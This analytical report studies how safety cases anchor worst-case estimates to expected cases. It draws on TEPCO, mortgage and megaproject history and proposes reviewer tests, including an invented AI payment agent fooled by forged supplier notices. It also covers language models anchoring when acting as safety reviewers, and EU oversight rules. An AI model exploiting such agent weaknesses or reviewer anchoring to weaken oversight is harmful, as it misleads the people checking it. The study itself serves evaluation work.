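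Missing knowledge can explain why a safety case left out a worse scenario only if nobody knew about that scenario. As far as the published record shows, nobody did in the case of Anthropic's unfiltered platforms. But TEPCO knew about its worse scenario after 2008, and the Nimrod's crews and maintenance staff knew facts that the assessors got wrong.

Analysts in the mortgage market had a severe scenario but underestimated its probability. Econlib (2013) quotes research showing that Lehman Brothers' analysts had calculated a 17.1% loss on subprime deals in their "Meltdown" scenario, compared with 1–6% in the three more favourable ones. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making sense of the subprime crisis*, found that analysts generally understood how disastrous a fall in house prices would be but thought it unlikely. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make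 So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reject the popular account in which insiders deceived borrowers and investors. They argue that people acted reasonably on beliefs about house prices that turned out to be far too optimistic. These findings concern the market and do not rule out political pressure on OFHEO.

### Flyvbjerg's dispute with the psychologists

Researchers who study large construction projects have argued about the same explanations for more than 20 years. In 2003, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo attributed overruns mainly to optimism. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, replied that they had underrated strategic misrepresentation, his term for deliberately "cooking" forecasts to get projects started. He thought overruns had persisted too long to be honest mistakes, because experts would have learned from them. Kahneman and Lovallo doubted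 that experts learn so reliably.

Both theories predict low cost estimates and high overruns, so a record of overruns cannot show which is right. Flyvbjerg relied partly on what forecasters told researchers. One consultant recalled an engineer explaining that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) notes that forecasters did not name optimism as a main cause of their errors, and rejects it as the primary and single cause. It also concedes that people may be unaware of their own optimism.

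Flyvbjerg and Kahneman continued the discussion in private and, by Flyvbjerg's account, agreed that optimism and misrepresentation both play a part. Optimism explains more when little is at stake, and misrepresentation explains more when a minister or chief executive badly wants the project. On this view, the student experiments are a poor guide to the motives behind a frontier AI company's safety case, since the company may have billions of dollars at stake in a release.

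Other researchers doubt that either kind of bias is the main problem. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, summarise work that attributes overruns to complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error, and some that found pessimistic estimates. They also criticise a study whose researchers found no optimism and assumed that misrepresentation must be the cause. Someone analysing safety cases could easily make the same mistake, for instance by treating evidence against anchoring at TEPCO as evidence that its managers were dishonest.

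### Starting from other projects

Reference-class forecasting changes the starting point, whatever the cause of the error. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) sets out three steps. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution. For costs, the calculation is

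budget = the project's own estimate × (1 + u)

where u is the overrun that a chosen share of past projects stayed within. Cantarelli and colleagues cite figures for rail of 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 68% for a 90% chance. A railway estimated at $1 billion would therefore need $1.4 billion or $1.68 billion.

The formula still uses the project's own estimate, so a promoter can manipulate the result. One who expects the 40% increase can submit $714 million instead of $1 billion and still end up with a $1 billion budget. Kahneman thought the method could also correct deliberate distortion if an independent body checked the figures, while Flyvbjerg expected less from it where politics was the main problem.

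Britain made the method compulsory for large government projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that average overruns fell from 38% in 50 earlier large public projects to 5% in 39 later transport projects. About 62% of the later projects stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, which did not use the method, 53% of 68 transport projects stayed within budget, against a target of 70%.

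This result is encouraging but probably overstates the effect. The American projects overran by only 8% on average without the method, so the 38% may be a poor baseline for modern transport projects. Park also left out cancelled projects and cost increases during early planning. The worst case can still be bad even when the average is good, as with one British project that overran by 176%.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive but mixed results. A long study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement. A study of 57 hydropower projects found that the method would have stopped some bad projects, but also some worth building.

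A reference-class forecast depends heavily on the choice of class, which can be so broad that it mixes unlike projects or so narrow that it contains too few. TEPCO made a kind of reference-class forecast when it used local tsunami records, but its class was too small. A worldwide class would have included the giant earthquakes in Chile and Alaska.

A new technology makes this harder. According to *Why are Megaprojects*, the method does not apply to radically different nuclear designs. Researchers estimating the cost of fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built, have proposed comparing them with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. A study of 44 first-of-a-kind chemical plants, described by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, offers some precedent for such a class. The plants cost more than twice their initial estimates.

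Past safety assessments might be a more useful reference class for frontier AI than earlier models, which are the obvious choice but have caused no catastrophe and are less capable than the model under review. Past assessments could show how often an important assumption turned out to be false, though not how much harm a false assumption would cause.

### When a mild worst case is right

Some critics think people already pay too much attention to the worst case. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2010) objects that people who reason this way consider only the downsides of acting and ignore the benefits. They also demand proof that a disaster is impossible, which nobody can supply. Their reasoning can support opposite conclusions: a nuclear plant might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power. It also rewards ignorance, because the less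 people know, the more they can imagine.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds a psychological reason in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When a danger arouses strong emotions, people tend to ignore how unlikely it is. He cites experiments involving electric shocks and arsenic, and public reactions to anthrax and abandoned waste dumps. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he warns against both panic and neglect and stresses that precautions also have costs. The two errors can occur together because, as Sunstein and Zeckhauser explain in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, people overrate dangers that come easily to mind and neglect others. A team preoccupied with a rogue AI might therefore overlook a badly configured filter.

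This can waste safeguards. For example, suppose an AI product has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $100 million in damage, and a 1 in 10 million chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected losses are $1 million and $100,000 a year. A company that can afford to halve only one of these risks should halve the first, even though the second is far more frightening.

But the answer depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. If the chance of the larger loss is really 1 in 100,000, its expected cost is $10 million a year and the priorities reverse. The software developers Jørgensen studied could not tell 80% confidence from 98%, so we have little reason to trust anyone's unaided judgement about probabilities this small.

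Self-interest can also distort complaints about a scenario's severity. In testimony to a US House committee, Covas (2024) argued that the Federal Reserve's market shock was implausibly severe because it struck instantly and assumed that banks would be unable to trade out of their positions for an unrealistically long time. He said this forced banks to misallocate capital. The argument may be correct, but banks would also benefit from an easier test.

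These objections are strongest against scenarios chosen only because they are horrifying. They are weaker against a search for anchored downsides, which is limited to scenarios at least as plausible as the stated one. A worst case close to the expected case can pass that test. The hand-picked recession nearly passed it for the invented bank's euro loans to its safer borrowers.

In any given assessment, three findings together would justify a mild worst case:

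- The assumptions it keeps from the expected case have evidence of their own, including evidence about what an opponent or a shared failure could do to them.
- A serious search that was free to change those assumptions found nothing both as plausible and much more harmful.
- For the more harmful but less plausible scenarios, further safeguards would cost more than the harm they could be expected to prevent, even with a generous allowance for error in the probabilities.

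Without the second finding, a mild worst case may still be correct, but nobody has good grounds for saying so.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Most of these cases are well documented because something went wrong, and inquiries, court cases and incident reports recorded the details. Cases that end safely rarely get this scrutiny, so this sample cannot show how common it is for worst-case estimates to be anchored to the expected case.

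Suppose that 100 of 1,000 safety cases have an anchored downside, and that 5% of the systems they cover fail, compared with 1% of the systems covered by the other 900. The first group would have five failures and the second nine. A researcher who studied only failures would find an anchored downside in 36% of them, although only 10% of all the safety cases had one.

Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators who know that water reached the generators can pick out the one trial calculation that predicted it from all the others. They also look for people to hold responsible, so their records may contain more about incentives than about how an engineer first arrived at a number.

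The thesis study avoids this kind of selection because the researchers recruited the students before anyone knew how late they would be. A similar study would randomly sample safety cases before anyone knew which systems would fail, and search each case for a worse but equally plausible scenario.

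## How a reviewer can test a stated worst case

A random sample of safety cases would show how common anchored downsides are, but a reviewer usually has one case to judge and little time. There is also no settled method to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that there is little stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and that developers' new practices often conflict with established ones.

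The cases and experiments described so far suggest eight tests for whether a stated worst case is anchored to the expected case. Nobody has tried the tests together as a single procedure, and nobody has tried the ones marked "proposal" at all.

| What the reviewer does | What an anchored answer looks like | Evidence for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes down their own downside before reading the developer's | The developer's is much milder, and no fact explains the difference | Proposal |
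| 2. Asks for the worst case at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | The three figures are nearly the same | Experiments with students and software developers |
| 3. Lists the inherited assumptions and asks for evidence for each | Most have none | Proposal, based on past failures |
| 4. Looks for an equally plausible but worse scenario | One turns up quickly | One small trial of pre-mortems |
| 5. Works back from an unacceptable loss | A short route leads there, and the assessment leaves it out | Proposal, though bank supervisors use the method |
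| 6. Checks which evidence the team re-examined | Only the alarming results | Proposal |
| 7. Compares successive versions | Small steps in the same direction | Proposal |
| 8. Compares past bounds with outcomes | Too many outcomes beyond the bounds | Standard statistics, untried on safety cases |

### An invented assessment

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay invoices for 200 client firms. One page of its assessment contains the following:

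- Expected case: the agent makes 1 million payments a year, averaging $5,000, and sends 1 in 10,000 to the wrong account. The company loses $500,000 a year.
- Evidence: in a three-month trial, the agent sent 25 of 250,000 payments to the wrong account.
- Worst case: the error rate triples, and the company loses $1.5 million a year.
- Safeguard: a person approves every payment above $50,000.
- Excluded result: in one exercise, the agent believed 6 of 20 forged notices that a supplier had changed its bank account. The team thought the forgeries were unrealistic and left the result out.
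- Worst case in earlier versions: $0.9 million, then $1.1 million, then $1.3 million.

### Starting without the developer's figure

The reviewer reads a description of the agent, its clients and its payments before seeing the company's worst case. Criminals already trick human clerks into paying the wrong account, so the reviewer might think of fraud and write down a worst-case loss of $10 million. The reviewer then sees that the company's figure is $1.5 million and has to work out why the two differ. In this example, they differ because the company considered only accidents.

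*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers judge the risk first and also decide for themselves how rigorous the argument needs to be, before comparing their view with the developer's. The rigor needed depends on how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and how well they could control it.

An outsider's figure may be too high because the outsider knows less about the system. The reviewer can also become anchored to the figure and defend it. A reviewer who writes down the reasons for the figure can more easily change it when the developer supplies a fact that undermines one of those reasons.

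The reviewer then asks the company's team what annual loss they would expect to exceed once in 10 years, once in 100 and once in 1,000. Suppose they answer $1.3 million, $1.5 million and $1.6 million. If losses followed a bell curve, the 1-in-1,000 loss would be about 2.4 times as far above the average as the 1-in-10 loss (3.09 standard deviations against 1.28). In the team's answers, it is only about 1.4 times as far above the expected $0.5 million ($1.1 million against $0.8 million). Fraud losses can rise much faster than a bell curve implies as their probability falls. If each tenfold fall in probability tripled the loss, the figures would be $1.3 million, $3.9 million and $11.7 million.

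The software developers described earlier ignored the confidence level, but each gave only one range. Someone who gives all three figures may spread them out just to look consistent, so the reviewer should ask a different team member for each figure. Similar answers can also be correct, for instance if a contract limits what the company can lose.

### Changing the assumptions

The stated worst case changes the error rate and keeps everything else. The reviewer can list what it keeps:

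| Inherited assumption | Evidence on the page | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments are accidents | None, since the trial had no attackers | Losses depend on how hard criminals try |
| Each error affects one payment | None | One forged notice redirects every later payment to that supplier |
| The person approving large payments would notice a wrong account | None | The safeguard fails along with the agent |
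| Future payments will resemble those in the trial | 250,000 payments | The error rate changes as new clients join |

OFHEO's default model and the Nimrod's hot duct show how much damage one false assumption can do. But every assessment rests on many assumptions, and a reviewer who asks about a long list of them could get a lot of useless paperwork from the developer. It makes sense to start with the assumptions that would increase the loss most if they were false.

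A reviewer can construct a worse scenario from the first two rows of the table. Criminals tell the agent that a large supplier has changed its bank account. Suppose the clients make 400 payments a month to that supplier, averaging $20,000 each, and the supplier complains after a month. The company loses $8 million, so the gap is at least $6.5 million.

The scenario also has to be as plausible as the company's own. If the agent accepts 30% of forged notices, as in the excluded exercise, criminals who tried ten such suppliers would have a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The company's scenario triples the error rate, but the trial had 25 errors in 250,000 payments, so the true rate is unlikely to be more than about 1.5 times the observed one unless conditions change. The fraud therefore looks at least as plausible as the tripled error rate.

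The torpedo trial suggests that a search like this can work. The reviewer will probably do better to name an assumption to drop than to ask only for another scenario. Students who were asked only for another scenario made just small changes to their original plan. A detailed story can seem more plausible than it is, so the reviewer could ask a colleague to rate both scenarios without knowing which is the developer's.

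A reviewer may find an even worse case by starting from a loss and working back to what could cause it, as in a reverse stress test. Suppose the company could not survive losing $30 million. The agent pays out $5 billion a year, or $13.7 million a day, so the company would lose that much in a little over two days if every payment went to the wrong account. Someone could cause this by altering the list of suppliers' bank details that the agent uses for all 200 clients. The person approving large payments might miss the change if they check payments against the same list.

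The reviewer would want to know who can edit the list and how soon anyone would notice a change. The answers may show that such an attack is extremely unlikely. Finding a route to a loss is not evidence that anyone will take it. The test can also fail if the reviewer picks a loss so small that an ordinary bad year would cause it.

### Checking the history of the figure

The company's team re-examined the forged notices because the result was alarming. It should also have asked whether the reassuring trial was realistic. If staff had checked the suppliers' bank details before the trial began, that trial would have been unrealistic too, but in a way that made the agent look safer. Anthropic's survey had a similar problem, because Anthropic followed up only with staff who had given high answers.

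It is reasonable to give alarming results extra attention, because they are more urgent and a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake than one that agrees with everything else. The reviewer can allow for this by running the same checks on a random sample of reassuring results.

The worst case rose by exactly $200,000 in each new version. If a team already accounts for everything it expects, nobody should be able to predict whether its next revision will go up or down. Three rises in a row would happen one time in eight if rises and falls were equally likely, so the direction alone is weak evidence. The equal steps are more suspicious, because new evidence would rarely change the figure by the same amount each time. The reviewer should ask what the company learned before each revision.

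This test can easily mislead, because the steps may come from a fixed rule or from steady growth in the number of payments. A sound estimate of a rare disaster may also fall slightly after every quiet year and then jump after an incident. TEPCO's tsunami figures rose in small steps even though its engineers had calculated the largest revision from scratch.

The company's past bounds provide a more exact test. Suppose it has given 20 "95%" bounds on annual losses from its other products, and the actual losses exceeded five of them. A sound bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the company should have expected about one miss. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of exactly k misses is

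P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k bounds out of 20. Adding up P(5) to P(20) gives 0.0026, or about 0.3%.

| Bounds exceeded, out of 20 | Chance of at least this many if the bounds are sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

Five misses are therefore a strong reason to distrust the company's bounds, including the new one, though they don't show why the bounds were too low. The evidence is much weaker if the misses weren't independent, since five losses caused by one cyberattack are closer to a single failure. A regulator who checks many companies may also find a bad record by chance. Among 100 companies with sound bounds, there is about a 23% chance that at least one has five or more misses.

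A good record is less informative than a bad one. If the bounds were really too low 20% of the time, there would still be a 41% chance of three misses or fewer. Developers also can't build up a record of predicting catastrophes, so they have to use more frequent events, such as the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates OpenAI forecast before release and then measured.

### Arguing against the starting value

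A reviewer who has already seen the developer's figure can still try to counteract its influence. The best-known method is to "consider the opposite", thinking of reasons why the starting value is wrong. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested this method on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter posing as a customer brought in a ten-year-old Opel and said he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. He told half of the experts that a friend thought this figure was too low or too high, respectively, and asked them for reasons against it. All the experts then estimated the car's value.

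| | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 marks | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-arguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Counter-arguments | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

Counter-arguments removed two thirds of the difference, even though the experts had the car in front of them throughout. This is impressive because, as Mussweiler and colleagues note, earlier researchers had found that warning people about the bias did not reduce it. But each group had only 15 experts. The experimenter also told them which way to argue, so the experiment doesn't show that people would use the method unprompted.

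A second study shows how the method can go wrong. Thirty-one students estimated the chances of two events in German politics, such as Chancellor Kohl winning the next election, after seeing a figure of 20% or 80% that they believed was random. Some listed three arguments for the event and others listed three against. Whichever figure they had seen, students gave higher estimates after arguing for the event than after arguing against it. Those who saw 80% and argued against the event even gave lower estimates on average than those who saw 20% and argued for it, though the study was too small for this last comparison to be strong evidence.

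If a reviewer asks only why a worst case might be too mild, the figure will probably rise even if it was already severe enough. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that this method can make an unbiased judgement less accurate. A reviewer can reduce this risk by also asking why the figure might be too severe and by requiring evidence for any change.

### When the reviewer is a language model

Anthropic had Mythos 5 review its August risk report, so the model saw the company's rating before commenting on it. Language models are also open to anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, with large differences between them. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models resist anchors when they are confident and remain susceptible when they are unsure, whether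 or not their answers are right. A model has good reason to be unsure about rare catastrophes, so its answers to questions about them may be susceptible to anchoring.

The closest experiment to a safety review is in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026). Eight models scored 20 texts, including summaries and code reviews, from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

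This may differ somewhat from anchoring in people. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, whereas a person adjusting from a starting value should end up lower after the lower score. The model may have taken any failing score as a sign that something was wrong. The prompt also included the attempt number, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the score. They tested only low scores, while a developer's rating in a safety case is usually reassuring.

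A second part of the study used messages that people had labelled for compliance with a company's rules. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it didn't see the older model's label, but only 11.3% when it did. This may be the most worrying result for a safety review, because a reviewer's job is to catch the developer's mistakes.

The remedies were unreliable. On one scoring task, asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step increased the average drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points, and telling it to ignore the earlier score left the drop at 0.46. But a warning prevented a wrong label from lowering GPT-4.1's accuracy on messages that the older model had labelled correctly. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found reasoning the most helpful of the methods it tested, though none removed the effect. These results come from different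 tasks and from models older than Mythos 5, so a developer would have to test any remedy on the model it uses.

Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out the earlier score. For a risk report, that means giving the model the evidence and asking it to rate the risk before showing it the developer's rating. A developer could also give one copy of the model a draft that rates the risk "very low" and another copy the same draft with the rating changed to "medium", then compare their reviews. This would test for anchoring in the strict sense, and it takes only minutes with a model.

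### What reviewers need, and what the EU Code provides

A reviewer needs more than the finished safety case to run most of these tests. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, covers some of what the safety case lacks. It applies to developers of the most advanced models on the EU market. Those who sign the Code agree to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees them.

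| What a reviewer needs | What the Code provides |
|---|---|
| A description of the system without the developer's conclusions | A description, but in the same report as the case for accepting the risk |
| The assumptions behind the assessment | Assumptions about how people will use the model, and foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the case |
| All test results, including any the team set aside | All results relevant to understanding the risk, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
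| Earlier versions and the reasons for changes | A log of how and why the report changed |
| Past bounds and what actually happened | No specific record |

The developer decides which results are relevant, so an exercise like the one with forged notices could still disappear.

The Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get round or switch off. It must also take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is close to comparing past bounds with outcomes. But the Code sets no minimum margin and no method for calculating one. A developer could add the same 30% to every estimate, as OFHEO did, but would have to justify it to the AI Office.

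Some of the Code's provisions push developers towards an adversarial worst case. When developers test a model, they must be as skilled at drawing out its abilities as the attackers in their own risk scenarios. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code describes 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so four people working full time could just about do that much work in 20 business days.

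The Code lets a developer skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, disregarding small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. The Code's definition of the earlier model does not require that outsiders tested it, so a series of small gains could apparently add up to a model very different from the last one outsiders tested.

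Under the Code, outside evaluators test the model, whereas most of the eight tests are about the developer's reasoning. Where appropriate, evaluators also receive past test results, which help them design better tests but give them a starting value for their own estimate. The Code does not require them to record that estimate before seeing the results. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

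The AI Office is better placed to examine the reasoning. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Office could ask for discarded results, earlier drafts and the record of past bounds.

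Martino Lena doubts that access will be enough, because developers do not have to disclose judgement calls, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. She proposes a public list of the types of choice involved, which would require developers to disclose what they chose without dictating the choice. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' methods and reporting formats differ too much for easy comparison. It also finds that assessments focus on the standard public release and cover other settings, such as special-access programmes for trusted users, less consistently. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms were also outside the standard release.
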